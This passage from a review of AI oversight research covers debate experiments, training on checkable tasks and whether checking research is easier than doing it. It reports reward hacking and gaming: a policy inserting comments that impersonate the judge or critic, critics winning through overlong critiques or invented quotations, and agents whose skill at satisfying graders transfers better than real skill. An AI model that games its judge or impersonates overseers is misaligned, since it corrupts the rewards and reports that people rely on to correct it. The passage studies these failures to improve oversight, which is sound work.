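Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Its larger benefit came later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak and so made the choice of when to stop training less important. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or the critic, and it did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training.

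The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them.

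In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helps only under certain conditions. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training. When the judge heard a critic as well as the model that wrote the answer, its macro-F1 rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and did not change significantly in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The improvement came mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique did as well as a longer exchange. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

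In experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read an exchange and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. In the single-adviser version, one model argued for an assigned answer, which could be false.

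| Judge | Exchange | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but their 57.6 percent accuracy is a poor basis for a reward, since guessing would have been right half the time. The judges who read debates also started 10 points lower than those with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. The increase on related questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant, though Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit carried over. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance.

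All three studies used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured whether debate helped. Kenton and colleagues call moving to tasks without such answers the most important open question.

### Training on what can be checked

The other main strategy is to train an agent on tasks that someone can check and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers might instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task they can score automatically.

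This requires three conditions. First, doing well on the predictions must reliably indicate skill at designing experiments. Second, that link must still hold after training, when the agent may be studying more capable models. Third, the agent must still perform well in real use. If existing tests don't measure honesty well, the first condition fails, and the agent may become excellent at predicting the results of uninformative tests.

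Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to use, because developers can keep training the agent on new data. This training can keep the agent's predictions accurate, but developers can't confirm that accurate predictions still indicate good experiments, because nobody can score the experiments.

Results on transfer are mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found worked on unseen tests and larger models, provided that the agents had optimised for several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but every transfer was from one measurable test to another. Kirgis and colleagues also mention work in which agents beat human experts at weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, but a program could score those results too.

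Kenton and colleagues found that skill at exploiting a judge's weaknesses can transfer to new problems better than skill at mathematics. When they rewarded correct answers, the policy got much less reward on new problems than on its training problems. This gap was smaller when the judge gave the reward, and the contrast was even clearer with only a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. An agent trained on checkable research could therefore transfer its ability to satisfy graders better than its ability to do research, much as Hacker Opus carried its hacking over to new graded tasks.

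Developers could test for this on research that is hard for the agent's supervisors but not for everyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, and finished projects whose results are too recent for the agent to know. If training on the checkable tasks also improved results on these, the first condition would be more credible. Developers would still have to infer whether the link holds for questions that no expert can settle.

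### Is checking easier than producing?

People who are more optimistic about automated alignment reply that checking research should remain easier than doing it. A reader can notice that an experiment has no control group without being able to design a better one. If this stays true as agents improve, people with AI assistance could keep giving useful rewards for work they couldn't have produced themselves.

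The rejected papers give this view some support. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues infer that models may be better at checking research than producing it, and that such reviews could serve as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The model also mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright, and it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. Another automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

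Human reviewers aren't very consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Averaging more reviews would reduce this disagreement, but not the shared errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

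Even when checking an answer is easier than producing one, that may not help the person in charge much. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at checking answers, not on how much better the critic was at checking answers than at writing them. Kenton and colleagues found another obstacle when they used the right answers to train critics. One critic learned to classify solutions accurately. Another, rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.
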